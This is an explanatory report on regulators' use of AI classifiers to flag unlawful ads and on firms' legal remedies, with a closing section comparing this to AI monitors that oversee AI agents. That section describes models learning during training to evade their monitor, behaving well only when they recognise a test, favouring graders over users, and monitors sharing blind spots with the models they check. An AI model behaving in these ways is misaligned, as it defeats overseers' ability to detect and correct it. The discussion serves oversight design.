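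Suppose the regulator in the earlier example keeps its threshold at 0.5 but says only that it lies between 0.35 and 0.5. The firm whose unlawful ad scores 0.7 can be sure of escaping only if it lowers the score to 0.35, which costs 3.5, so a cautious firm gives up and the classifier flags the ad. The regulator deters evasion as well as it would with the stricter threshold, and the compliant ad at 0.4 still passes. But the owner of the compliant ad doesn't know it is safe, and may spend 0.5 on rewording it unnecessarily.

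This depends on firms preparing for the worst, as Hikri and Rosenfeld assume. If the firm has learned that the threshold is four times as likely to be 0.5 as 0.35, it can pay 2 for an 80% chance of gaining 3. That gives it an average profit of 0.4, so it takes the gamble and escapes.

Hikri and Rosenfeld found that the best amount of uncertainty generally lies between the extremes. On artificial data built to show the effect, a standard gaming-resistant classifier was right 88.4% of the time. One concealed among three possibilities was right 99.2% of the time and placed less burden on those who deserved to pass. In another simulation, this social burden first fell and then rose as the number of possibilities grew. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that an outside body should limit how vague the decision-maker may be. For a state regulator, that body could be a court or parliament.

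A regulator can disclose all its classifiers and still make them hard to game if it picks one at random each time it scans an ad. In the simulations from *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, this approach remained robust when people knew every classifier, because they could not know which one they would face. A reworded ad that escapes two classifiers out of three has a one-in-three chance of being flagged on each scan, and about an 80% chance of being flagged at least once in four weekly scans. Two identical ads may be treated differently in the same week. That would be hard to defend if the software imposed penalties, but it is easier to accept when the software only selects ads for a person to read.

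Random audits work in a similar way. The regulator has to keep secret which ads it will check, because firms could otherwise clean up only those, as Meta did with the searches it expected from Japanese officials. But it can announce the audit rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that hiding the rate gains nothing in a single encounter, because firms respond to the rate they expect and may underestimate the real one. Firms that overestimated a secret rate would be more cautious than necessary, but a regulator can't count on this for long.

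### What to publish and what to withhold

A regulator doesn't have to treat everything about its system as equally sensitive.

| Information | Use to an honest firm | Use to a firm that wants to evade |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, guidance and past rulings | Can comply before publishing | Can build an imitation of a language-model classifier |
| Overall precision and recall | Can judge how much a flag means | Learns its general odds, but not how to improve them |
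| Error rates for each rule | Can see where wrong flags are common | Learns which rules the classifier enforces poorly |
| Audit rate | Knows that evasive competitors run a risk | Can calculate whether evasion pays |
| Keyword lists, prompts or the model itself | Can test a draft | Can reword a draft until it passes |

The rules have to be public, however firms use them, because nobody can comply with a rule they can't read. The case for publishing overall error rates is nearly as clear, since knowing that a classifier catches 65% of breaches doesn't tell an advertiser which words to change. The figure might encourage a firm to break the rules if it had assumed the software caught everything, but it would deter a firm that had assumed the software caught very little.

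Publishing error rates for each rule is riskier. If a regulator announced that its classifier caught only 20% of ads with strong appeal to children, some firms would take more risks with that rule. The regulator could improve the classifier before publishing the figure, or publish it while announcing that it is auditing more ads under that rule.

The model and its prompt are the most useful to evaders, because a firm with an exact copy could test thousands of drafts without anyone noticing. Withholding them is reasonable, but a firm with a similar model can already do something close to this. Secrecy may therefore fail without the regulator knowing, so the regulator needs random audits even if it keeps the model secret.

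The ASA's disclosures about its alcohol trial come close to this division. The Berlin authority has a good reason to keep its keywords secret, but that reason doesn't apply to KIVI's hit rate, from which publishers couldn't work out which words to avoid.

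## What can a firm do if it is wrongly flagged?

A wrongly flagged firm can usually do nothing until the regulator contacts it, because it doesn't know about the flag. When a letter arrives, the firm can reply and send evidence, although American courts will rarely review the letter. The firm usually gets enforceable rights to reasons and an appeal only when the regulator imposes a formal sanction. No reported case seems to involve a firm contesting a flag from a content regulator's own AI, so lawyers have to reason from cases about human decisions or about individuals.

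| Stage | Notice | Reasons and evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | At most a general statement on the regulator's website | None | None for companies; individuals in Europe can object under data-protection law |
| Flag | Usually none | None | None |
| Letter | The letter itself | The objection, but rarely the software's output | A reply to the regulator; American courts usually refuse to hear a challenge |
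| Sanction | Yes | Reasons for the decision, and often access to the file | Internal review, a court or both |

### While the software scans

Regulators can read a firm's public ads without its permission, and they generally don't have to tell the firm that they also use software to read them. In Recommendation 2024-5, adopted in December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) urged American agencies to list on their websites the algorithmic tools they meaningfully use to look for violations, along with the sources and nature of the data. The FDA has announced that it uses AI to find and review drug ads, but a drug company still can't tell whether the agency scans its website, its Facebook ads or both.

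*Datenverarbeitung beim Einsatz des Aufsichtstools "KIVI"*, a privacy notice from the German authority Medienanstalt Rheinland-Pfalz, lists X, TikTok, Telegram and YouTube among the platforms from which KIVI collects data. The data can include photographs, political opinions and information about a person's sexual orientation. People can ask whether the authority holds data about them and request access, correction or deletion. They can also object to the processing for reasons specific to their situation.

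These rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people, not companies. A self-employed influencer could use an access request to find out about a flag that staff had already rejected, if the authority still had the data, but a brewery that trades as a limited company could not.

#### KIVI's disputed legal basis

The German authorities have used KIVI for years without a law that mentions such software. They rely on their general responsibility for supervising online services under the states' treaty on the protection of minors, according to Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). Two AfD members asked Thuringia's government what entitled the state's authority to read web pages and profiles automatically without prior suspicion. In its reply, published by the Thüringer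 Landtag, the government cited the authority's duties under media law and a general clause in the state's data-protection act, and said that acting against criminal content was undoubtedly in the public interest.

Posts and pictures can reveal someone's religion or politics. The GDPR lets a public body process such data for a substantial public interest, but only under a law with "suitable and specific measures" to protect the people concerned. A general duty to look for unlawful content contains few such measures.

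The German states now want a specific law because using AI in this field affects fundamental rights, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They haven't conceded that the current use is unlawful. Until the law takes effect, someone facing a KIVI case can dispute the legal basis for using the tool, but a court might still accept evidence that an authority had collected improperly.

#### The draft law

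The heads of the 16 state governments approved the new section 109a of the Interstate Media Treaty on June 25, 2026. It would let the authorities use software to check text, pictures, sound and video from broadcasters and online services for possible breaches. They could process personal data only as needed to assess the content, and could not use the software to search for a particular person. They would have to assess the risks to data protection before using the software.

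The provision also covers content behind access restrictions. The notes to an earlier version, *Ninth State Treaty amending state treaties on media law* (2025), give paywalls and age checks as examples and exclude private communication. KIVI does not currently collect from closed or restricted groups, so the law would permit more than the tool does.

Private broadcasters welcomed a legal basis but wanted a narrower one. Their association, VAUNET, argued in *Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder zur Anpassung des Medienstaatsvertrags* (2025) that licensed channels and professional editorial sites are not the source of hate and depictions of violence, so the authorities don't need to scan them. The approved text still covers both. VAUNET also wanted the authorities to use only their own software, because outside AI companies might train models on copyrighted programmes. The states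 did not adopt that restriction, which would have caused problems for KIVI because it relies on Amazon's image recognition.

The internet industry objected most to a different paragraph, which would require online platforms to give the authorities a data interface for the software on request, where this is technically and economically reasonable. Such an interface could get around blocks like Meta's. In its *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder* (2025), the industry association eco asked the states to drop the requirement. It argued that automated supervision should not expose more personal data than a manual search would, and that platforms must remain free to use tools against scraping. It pointed out that data-protection authorities in France and Malta had fined companies for failing to protect users from scrapers. eco also saw a possible conflict with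 the Digital Services Act, which already sets common EU rules for how online services must handle illegal content.

The drafters' notes partly address this by specifying that the interface would supply only publicly accessible data, not data from contracts or stored behind accounts. A platform could therefore satisfy the authorities while continuing to block other scrapers, and might reveal less than a scraper would collect. Because of the same limit, the interface would not supply the restricted content that the authorities may otherwise check.

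Unlike the December 2025 version, the approved text includes a sentence that leaves the EU's E-Commerce Directive unaffected. This could weaken the interface requirement considerably. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive prevents a member state from imposing general duties on platforms established in another member state. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so it could argue that the requirement doesn't bind it.

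The timetable has not visibly changed since June. In August, the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) presented the same wording of section 109a to the city's parliament and warned that editorial changes were still possible. The heads of government plan to sign the treaty by January 2027, and the state parliaments still have to ratify it. It is due to take effect on August 1, 2027.

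### Once the software has flagged something

The firm has no say when a reviewer decides whether to reject the flag or pursue it, which is the step that matters most to the firm.

Section 109a would regulate this step more closely than the British or American rules do. A person would have to check each flag without delay. If that person could not confirm the suspected breach, the authority would have to delete the personal data immediately. The data would have to be deleted within 30 days even if nobody had checked the flag, so an authority with a backlog would lose correct flags as well as wrong ones.

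The deletion rule covers personal data, so it protects someone in a photograph more clearly than a company whose slogan the software misclassified. Deletion also makes errors harder to trace, because an influencer's later access request will return nothing, even if KIVI has wrongly flagged the same account every month for a year. Before deleting the data, the authority may anonymise or pseudonymise them for training if it needs them to detect breaches, so the error could still be used to improve KIVI.

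The authorities would also have to validate the software before using it and regularly afterwards, and publish the main results of its use every year. The draft sets no minimum precision or recall and leaves the details to joint rules that the authorities will write themselves. If the yearly report included both the number of flags and the number confirmed, a firm could tell a court how often KIVI's flags are wrong.

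#### The rule on automated decisions

A wrongly flagged company has to rely on administrative law rather than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 gives a "data subject", meaning a human being, a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. The GDPR protects personal data, and a company's advertising does not become personal data when software flags it.

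Sole traders and influencers can invoke Article 22, but only against decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a loan. An influencer could argue by analogy that a flag is a decision if reviewers almost always follow it. This argument would probably fail against the German authorities, whose staff rejected about three out of four KIVI flags in the period to April 2024. It would have a better chance where reviewers uphold nearly every flag.

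The UK relaxed its own version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That version also protects only individuals.

### When a letter arrives

Most firms first learn of a problem through a letter or email from the regulator. They learn what the regulator objects to, but often not how the regulator found the ad. Whether the objection is right matters more than whether a machine found the ad, but a firm that knows about the software can check for typical errors, such as a model having classified a slogan without the picture next to it, and can ask whether a person looked at both.

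ACUS recommended that agencies tell a firm whether an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for an action against it. Section 109a would require German authorities to tell the affected provider if they used software when taking supervisory measures. VAUNET had also asked for an explanation of how and to what extent the software influenced the decision. In the UK, the ASA already notes in its published rulings when its AI monitoring system found the ad.

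Under ACUS's wording, if a classifier picks one ad out of 10,000 and a lawyer then writes the objection, the agency could argue that the letter was based on the lawyer's analysis, even though nobody would have read the ad without the classifier. ACUS also recommended that agencies set up effective ways to complain about these tools and train the staff who rely on them.

The recommendation has had little visible effect. ACUS can't compel agencies to follow its advice, and some of the policies it cited are no longer in force. These included an executive order by President Biden and a White House budget office memorandum that listed practices including notice of AI use and human reconsideration of adverse decisions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memorandum that April. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Kazia Nowacki, ACUS's deputy research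 director, argued that the recommendation fits the new administration's policies too, but she named no agency that had adopted it. The law firms that have analysed the FDA's recent letters don't mention any disclosure of the kind ACUS proposed.

#### Replying

A British advertiser that receives an informal approach from the ASA can agree to change the ad, which normally closes the matter. If it refuses, the ASA can open a formal investigation. The advertiser then sees the objections, submits its evidence and comments on a draft before the ASA's Council decides.

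The advertising code puts the burden of proof on advertisers, who must hold documentary evidence for any objective claim before they publish the ad. A firm with good trial data for "lowers cholesterol" can rebut a wrong flag in one email, but an equally honest firm that kept no records will struggle. Firms can't use documents to settle whether a cartoon fox appeals to children, and the ASA's model was also weakest on such questions.

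German authorities generally have to hear a firm's side before they issue an order against it. VAUNET wanted a person to check the case before the authority asks for that response, arguing that using AI in supervision considerably affects the constitutionally protected freedom of the media. Section 109a would largely meet this demand by requiring a human check straight after the flag.

#### Why courts won't review a warning letter

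A drug company that disagrees with an FDA letter can reply with its reasons and appeal to more senior officials, but it usually can't sue. In the leading case, *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), makers of ear candles, which are hollow candles burned with one end in the ear, asked a court to set aside warning letters in which the FDA had called the candles unlawful medical devices.

American courts review only "final" agency action. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the FDA's letters to the device makers met neither condition. The FDA had asked for voluntary correction and warned that it might act later, so it had not yet decided to act. The letters also imposed no new duty, because the law on medical devices already applied to the makers.

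A firm that wrongly receives an FDA warning letter is in a bad position. The FDA publishes these letters, so investors, customers and lawyers looking for clients can read them. If the firm complies, it has little left to sue over, but if it ignores the letter, it may have to wait for a seizure, an injunction or a prosecution before it can show a judge that the FDA was wrong.

A wrongly flagged firm has two partial remedies. In *Sackett v. EPA*, decided two months after the ear-candle case, the Supreme Court let a couple challenge an Environmental Protection Agency order that required them to restore their land and exposed them to daily penalties. Courts may therefore review a letter that imposes a duty of its own, whatever the agency calls it. A firm can also sue over a threat to prosecute its speech rather than over a letter. The drugmaker Amarin did this in 2015 so that it could give doctors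 truthful information about an unapproved use of its heart drug, and a New York judge ruled in its favour at a preliminary stage.

If AI makes letters cheaper to produce, this gap in review will matter more. An agency that sends thousands of letters a year instead of ten can do a good deal of damage to firms even at a low error rate, and no court would routinely see the errors.

#### When lawful content disappears

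Regulators often get ads changed or removed without ordering anything. This is quick and cheap, but some of the content may have been lawful.

The Supreme Court dealt with an early version of the problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but it mentioned possible prosecution, and a police officer later visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the titles. The court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so.

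A regulator that asks a platform to remove an AI-flagged ad may be on either side of that line. The platform has little reason to resist, since it loses only one ad among millions. The advertiser would have to prove that the regulator applied pressure and, which is harder, that the pressure caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who said federal officials had pushed social networks to remove posts could not sue, because they had not adequately linked the officials' contacts to the harm they feared.

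Misleading advertising has no constitutional protection in the United States, so the main concern with ads is false positives. Political content is more sensitive, because an election regulator that mistakenly reports a satirical deepfake to a platform as deceptive may silence someone during a campaign, when speech matters most.

In Britain, the ASA resolves many cases informally. In 2024 advertisers changed or withdrew about 120 ads after ASA action for every ruling the ASA published. Most of these changes were probably justified, since specialists had judged the ads. But a firm that disagrees may find it cheaper to drop a slogan than to defend it, and the ASA publishes no estimate of how many ads would have survived a formal investigation. The courts have not objected to the system as such. In 2001 the High Court rejected the vitamin seller Matthias Rath's argument that the code was too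 informal to justify restricting freedom of expression.

Firms in the EU have somewhat more recourse. Under the Digital Services Act, an authority that formally orders a platform to remove illegal content must give reasons, and the platform must tell whoever posted the content about the order. If the authority only reports an ad and the platform decides to remove it, the platform must give the reasons. The firm can complain to the platform (very small platforms are exempt) and take the dispute to an independent body. The firm may still never learn that a regulator's AI flagged the ad.

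### When the regulator imposes a sanction

#### How much process is due

American agencies may not take a firm's money without due process of law, which protects companies as well as people. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the usual guide to what this requires. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his file, and argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

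- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost because he had been able to answer in writing and could have a full hearing afterwards, and because the court thought medical reports made serious errors unlikely.

Suppose an agency fined firms $10,000 each based on a classifier's flags, and 40% of the flags were correct. Without any human check, 60 of every 100 fines would be wrong. Letting each firm reply in writing might cost the agency $200 a case. If the replies exposed three-quarters of the errors, the agency would spend $20,000 per 100 cases and prevent $450,000 in wrongful fines. A court would very probably require the agency to give firms at least this chance to reply.

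If a specialist then reviewed the flags, confirming all the correct ones and rejecting 90% of the wrong ones, the agency would issue 46 fines, six of them (13%) wrong. Written replies would still be worth their cost, but oral hearings at $5,000 a case would cost $230,000 and prevent at most $60,000 in wrongful fines. This resembles the result in Eldridge's case, where written submissions were enough.

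The answer changes when breaches are rare. If only 6% of flags were right, the same specialist would approve about 15 fines per 100 flags, 61% of them wrong. Hearings for those firms would cost about $77,000 and could prevent up to $94,000 in wrongful fines. The same procedure may therefore be adequate when a classifier is used in one industry but not when it is used in another.

Judges don't apply the test as a formula, and in *Mathews* the court warned against judging a procedure by statistics alone. But the example shows why error rates are so useful to a firm in court. Without them, the firm can only assert that the risk of error is high.

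The closest American cases involve individuals. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to go to trial over a secret algorithm that scored their performance, because they had no way to check their scores for mistakes. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed a due-process claim over MiDAS, Michigan's automated fraud-detection system, to proceed. An advertiser whose fine depended on a score it couldn't check would have a similar complaint.

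Many agencies would need a formal proceeding before fining anyone. The FDA can fine drugmakers for false or misleading consumer ads only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose penalties for fraud through its own judges, because defendants are entitled to a jury. In cases like that, an agency could sue on the basis of a flag, but it would still have to prove its case in court.

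#### Whether the decision makes sense

A firm can also ask an American court to overturn an agency's final decision as "arbitrary and capricious". The court checks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its conclusion, but doesn't decide the case afresh. It usually considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time.

An agency that wrote "our model scored this ad at 0.83" would probably lose a challenge, because a score doesn't explain what is wrong with the ad. If it wrote that the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline" implies help with weight control, and cited the rule, it could well win, even if the model had suggested both the explanation and the rule. An agency that copied a mistaken explanation from its model would risk losing, because the explanation has to fit the evidence.

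Courts are much less willing to ask why the agency picked this firm. A brewery can't normally escape a fine by showing that the classifier missed ten competitors with the same slogan. Most complaints about unequal recall would therefore fail, even if they were well founded.

#### Reasons and files in the EU

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out a right to good administration. Before a public body acts against a person or company, it must hear them and let them see their file. It must also give reasons for its decision. The article applies to EU institutions, but the Court of Justice requires national authorities to respect the same principles when they apply EU law, for example when they fine a firm for an unlabelled deepfake.

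How much a firm gets to see of the software depends on how the authority uses it. If the authority cites a detector's result to prove that AI made a picture, the firm has a strong argument for seeing the result and the detector's error rates. If the software only flagged an ad that an official then judged misleading, the authority can reply that the ad itself is the evidence. Courts haven't settled how much information about the classifier the case file should include in such cases.

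#### Germany

A firm can challenge a German media authority's order in the administrative courts. If it is fined, it can lodge an objection within two weeks, and a local court hears the case if the authority upholds the fine. The new treaty would allow larger fines, of up to €1.5 million, for many breaches of media law. It would also let authorities drop cases of little public interest, which might help a small publisher that committed a trivial breach.

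After a reviewer confirms a concrete suspicion, Section 109a would allow the authorities to use personal data only for their own proceedings and to pass it to other authorities only for investigating and prosecuting certain crimes. An AfD member in North Rhine-Westphalia alleged in a parliamentary question that the authorities pass KIVI's results to the domestic intelligence service, which the draft does not clearly permit.

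After six months, authorities would have to delete the personal data KIVI had gathered unless proceedings were pending. The same treaty would extend the period for prosecuting these breaches of media law from six months to 24, so an authority could still open a case after deleting the data but could no longer rely on it.

A second part of the reform is now in consultation. It would make the existing expert commission on youth protection advisory and give its decisions to the heads of the media authorities, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt*. Supporters expect faster decisions, but a firm fighting a wrong flag would lose a panel that can overrule the authority's staff.

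#### Challenging an ASA ruling

An advertiser has 21 days to ask for an independent review of an ASA ruling. It must either present new evidence, with a good reason for not submitting it earlier, or show a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process. The reviewer can't overturn the ruling but can send it back to the Council, which makes the final decision. The ASA normally publishes the ruling in the meantime, so an advertiser that wins its review may already have had the bad publicity.

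Firms can then go to the High Court, which has accepted since 1989 that it can review the ASA's decisions. The court looks for unfairness and legal errors and leaves questions of judgement to the ASA. In 2014, for example, Sainsbury's failed to overturn the rejection of its complaint about a Tesco price comparison. A wrongly flagged advertiser would have a good case if the ASA had ignored its evidence, but a poor one if it merely disagreed with the ASA about whether a cartoon in its ad appeals to children.

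### Why there is no test case

Firms have rarely had reason to go to court over a flag. A firm never hears about a flag that a reviewer rejects. If the reviewer confirms it, the firm can often end the matter by editing one sentence, which costs far less than hiring lawyers.

Even a firm that contests a ruling will probably not challenge the classifier. By the time the firm receives the ruling, a specialist has adopted the objection, and the dispute is about whether the ad breaks the rule. The firm could win without anyone examining the model. So we can infer little from the absence of cases about classifiers as to how often wrong flags harm firms.

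Cases are more likely where the software's output is the evidence, as with AI-content detectors, or where the law requires the regulator to disclose that it used software. If the German treaty takes effect on schedule, providers facing supervisory measures will know from August 2027 whether the regulator used software.

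## What does this imply for AI systems that oversee other AI systems?

A classifier can sort far more AI output than people can read, but regulators' experience suggests that a low number of flags is weak evidence that an AI system is behaving well. The evidence is even weaker when the classifier and the system it checks make similar mistakes, as models from the same supplier often do. The comparison with regulation has limits because an AI model has no money to lose and its developer can inspect and retrain it.

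### Classifiers and monitors

In AI safety, a monitor is an AI system that checks the behaviour or output of another AI system. For example, a company might let an AI agent write software overnight while a monitor reads the agent's log and flags suspicious steps, such as deleting a test that the code had failed. An engineer reviews the flags in the morning. The ASA does much the same when its model flags an ad written by a chatbot and a specialist reviews the flag.

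When breaches are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, both in policing content and in overseeing AI systems. If one step in 100,000 is sabotage and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, the engineer gets about 100 false alarms for each act of sabotage.

Recall is just as hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it had the impression that similar misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

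Random checks help, as they do with ads, but an agent's log is harder to sample. An agent might do damage through 20 steps that each look harmless, so an engineer checking random steps could read several of them without noticing a problem. The engineer would have to sample whole tasks, which take much longer to read.

OpenAI has arranged something close to the ASA's check of unflagged ads. According to the plan quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The search will include failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

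#### Training against the monitor

A firm that rewrites an ad until its checker passes it may still be breaking the rule, and a developer can unintentionally train a model to get past its monitor in the same way. If the developer penalises the model in training whenever the monitor flags something, the flags may disappear because the model has learned to behave well or because it has learned to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

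Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes related evidence from the group's earlier work with OpenAI. As reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of the grader that scored their attempts over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

A developer can guard against this by keeping a second monitor out of training and using it only for measurement. If flags from the training monitor fall by 90% and flags from the second fall by 10%, the model has probably learned to avoid the training monitor. A content regulator could similarly reserve one classifier for measurement and never contact advertisers because of its flags, so that they get no feedback to learn from.

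#### Controlling what the monitor sees

Meta cleaned up the results of searches it expected Japanese officials to run. An AI model could similarly behave well only when it recognises a test. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate this possibility more deeply.

A developer can also leave gaps in a monitor's coverage, even by accident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that risk depends partly on whether a company's monitors cover everywhere the company runs a model. A monitor can't check an internal experiment that nobody connected to it, just as the ASA's software can't check an ad it never captured.

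### When the writer and the checker share a model

A brewery may write its ads with a model from the same supplier as the regulator's model without either of them knowing. If four suppliers had equal shares of the market, a quarter of advertisers would share the regulator's supplier by chance. KIVI already relies on Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, according to Thüringer Landtag, and other companies can buy the same service.

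An AI overseer may share the blind spots of the system it oversees. For example, a model that fails to recognise that "Gentle on the Waistline" implies help with weight control may suggest the slogan to the brewery and then pass the finished ad for the regulator.

The problem can arise even if every firm is honest. Suppose brewers screen 100 rule-breaking drafts with a model that catches 65. They correct those and publish the other 35 in good faith. If the regulator uses the same model with the same instructions, it will flag almost none of the 35 and may conclude that the industry complies. A checker with the same recall but unrelated errors would flag about 23.

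#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It did this for each pair of models, using answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with four options. The other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

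| Leaderboard | Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% |

Some of this agreement probably comes from the exam questions, which include tempting wrong answers that people fall for too. But misleading ads can also be easy to misread, so a regulator shouldn't expect the problem to disappear outside exams.

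Buying from a different supplier helps only somewhat. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and a shared base architecture with about 8 more. On Helm, a shared developer was associated with only 2 points more, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than an average pair. The researchers had no consistent information on architecture for Helm, so the two sets of estimates aren't strictly comparable.

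A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A regulator that compared the two models' answers to find mistakes would have missed nearly all the errors that both made.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. This task is closer to judging an ad because it has no answer key. They compared the models' ratings with human ratings for 450 of the résumé-job pairs. For two models from different companies, the errors typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because if a human gave an odd rating, every sensible model would appear to make the same error.

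These models date from 2025 or earlier. More accurate models shared more errors, so current ones may share more still, but a regulator would have to test the models it uses to find out.

#### What a second checker adds

A regulator can't tell from the leaderboard figures how many breaches two classifiers would both miss. A classifier that answers only "breach" or "no breach" can give only one wrong answer about any ad, so two such classifiers always agree when both are wrong. The regulator needs to know how often both are wrong about the same ad.

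Suppose each classifier misses 35% of breaches, as the ASA's model did in the alcohol trial, and the regulator reviews any ad that either one flags. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%. If their errors coincide, they miss 35%, and the second classifier has added nothing. In between, with a miss rate *m* and a correlation ρ between the two classifiers' misses:

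share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The last column applies this to the 240 possible breaches in the reconstruction of the alcohol trial.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 29 |
| 0.25 | 18% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 57 |
| 0.75 | 29% | 70 |
| 1 | 35% | 84 |

A second classifier with independent errors also wrongly flags compliant ads that the first one cleared. In the reconstruction, adding it would catch 55 more breaches, but wrong flags would rise from 234 to about 460 and precision would fall from 40% to about 31%.

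A regulator can measure how much two classifiers' errors overlap by taking 100 known breaches, finding the 35 that the first classifier misses, and running the second on those. If the second misses about 12 of them, its errors are roughly independent of the first one's. If it misses 30, it catches only five breaches that the first missed. The test set must include breaches that people found without the first classifier's help, which random audits can also supply.

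A less accurate checker can be the better addition if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a specialist who reads ads without seeing the classifier's verdicts misses 45% of breaches, but independently of the classifier. Together, the specialist and the classifier miss about 16%. If the classifier were instead paired with a second model that misses only 30%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.75 with the classifier's, the pair would miss about 27%.

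People may well make different mistakes from a language model. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. A simple program that checks for a missing statement of alcoholic strength would probably make different mistakes too.

#### Errors that follow a firm

Overlapping errors also affect firms that a classifier wrongly flags. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none.

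An advertiser could face something similar if several platforms and regulators used language models. If one of them flagged a compliant ad, the others would be more likely to flag it too. An official might then treat the second wrong flag as confirmation of the first.

#### AI judges and similar models

Developers often use one model to grade another's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key for other models. These judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

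Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 questions right, a weaker model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the judge accepts all nine. It also rejects the weaker model's correct answers on the five questions that only the judge got wrong. The weaker model's score is therefore 64 instead of 60.

The judges scored stronger models too low because they couldn't recognize correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. This matters if a developer uses a small, cheap monitor to check a more capable model, since the monitor may flag good work that it can't follow.

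*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even those from other families. The average correlation between a judge's scores and the other models' similarity to it was 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since an accurate model deserves a high score and also tends to resemble a good judge. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, a significant relationship remained for every judge, including the best. The effect of similarity was larger for small models.

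Both papers tested general questions rather than advertising rules. Their results are good reason for a regulator to check whether its classifier is lenient towards ads written by models similar to it, but they don't show how much leniency to expect. The ASA could measure this by having several companies' models write mock ads with the same known faults and comparing how many of each model's ads its classifier catches.

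### Where the comparison breaks down

A large fine can deter a brewery because its managers want to keep the company's money. This lets a regulator deter most cheating by auditing only 2% of ads. The same approach doesn't work on an AI model, which has no assets and no legal liability. The law has to act on the developer, which can pay a fine or lose access to a market.

Employees can object to what their firm does or report it to the authorities. The public learned about Meta's clean-up of its ad searches through internal documents. A company that replaces a team of copywriters with copies of one model loses some of this protection, because the copies may all have the same fault and there may be nobody left to notice it.

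In other ways, a developer is much better placed than a content regulator. It can run the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time. It can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, or study its internal calculations. A regulator that suspects a brewery of disguising a claim has only the finished ad unless it can get the drafts. A developer that finds a fault can also retrain the model, though it then has to check that retraining has removed the fault and not only reduced the number of flags.

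Models can also adapt faster than firms. An advertiser may wait weeks for a regulator's letter, but a model in reinforcement learning can receive a score for every attempt. This kind of adaptation stops when training ends, although the model can still respond to what it encounters during a task. The risk of learned evasion is therefore greatest during training. According to Apollo Research, outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version, shortly before its release.

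### How people oversee AI developers

#### The EU AI Office

The European Commission oversees the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission was adding 38 people to the office and reserved the right to interview companies' staff, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

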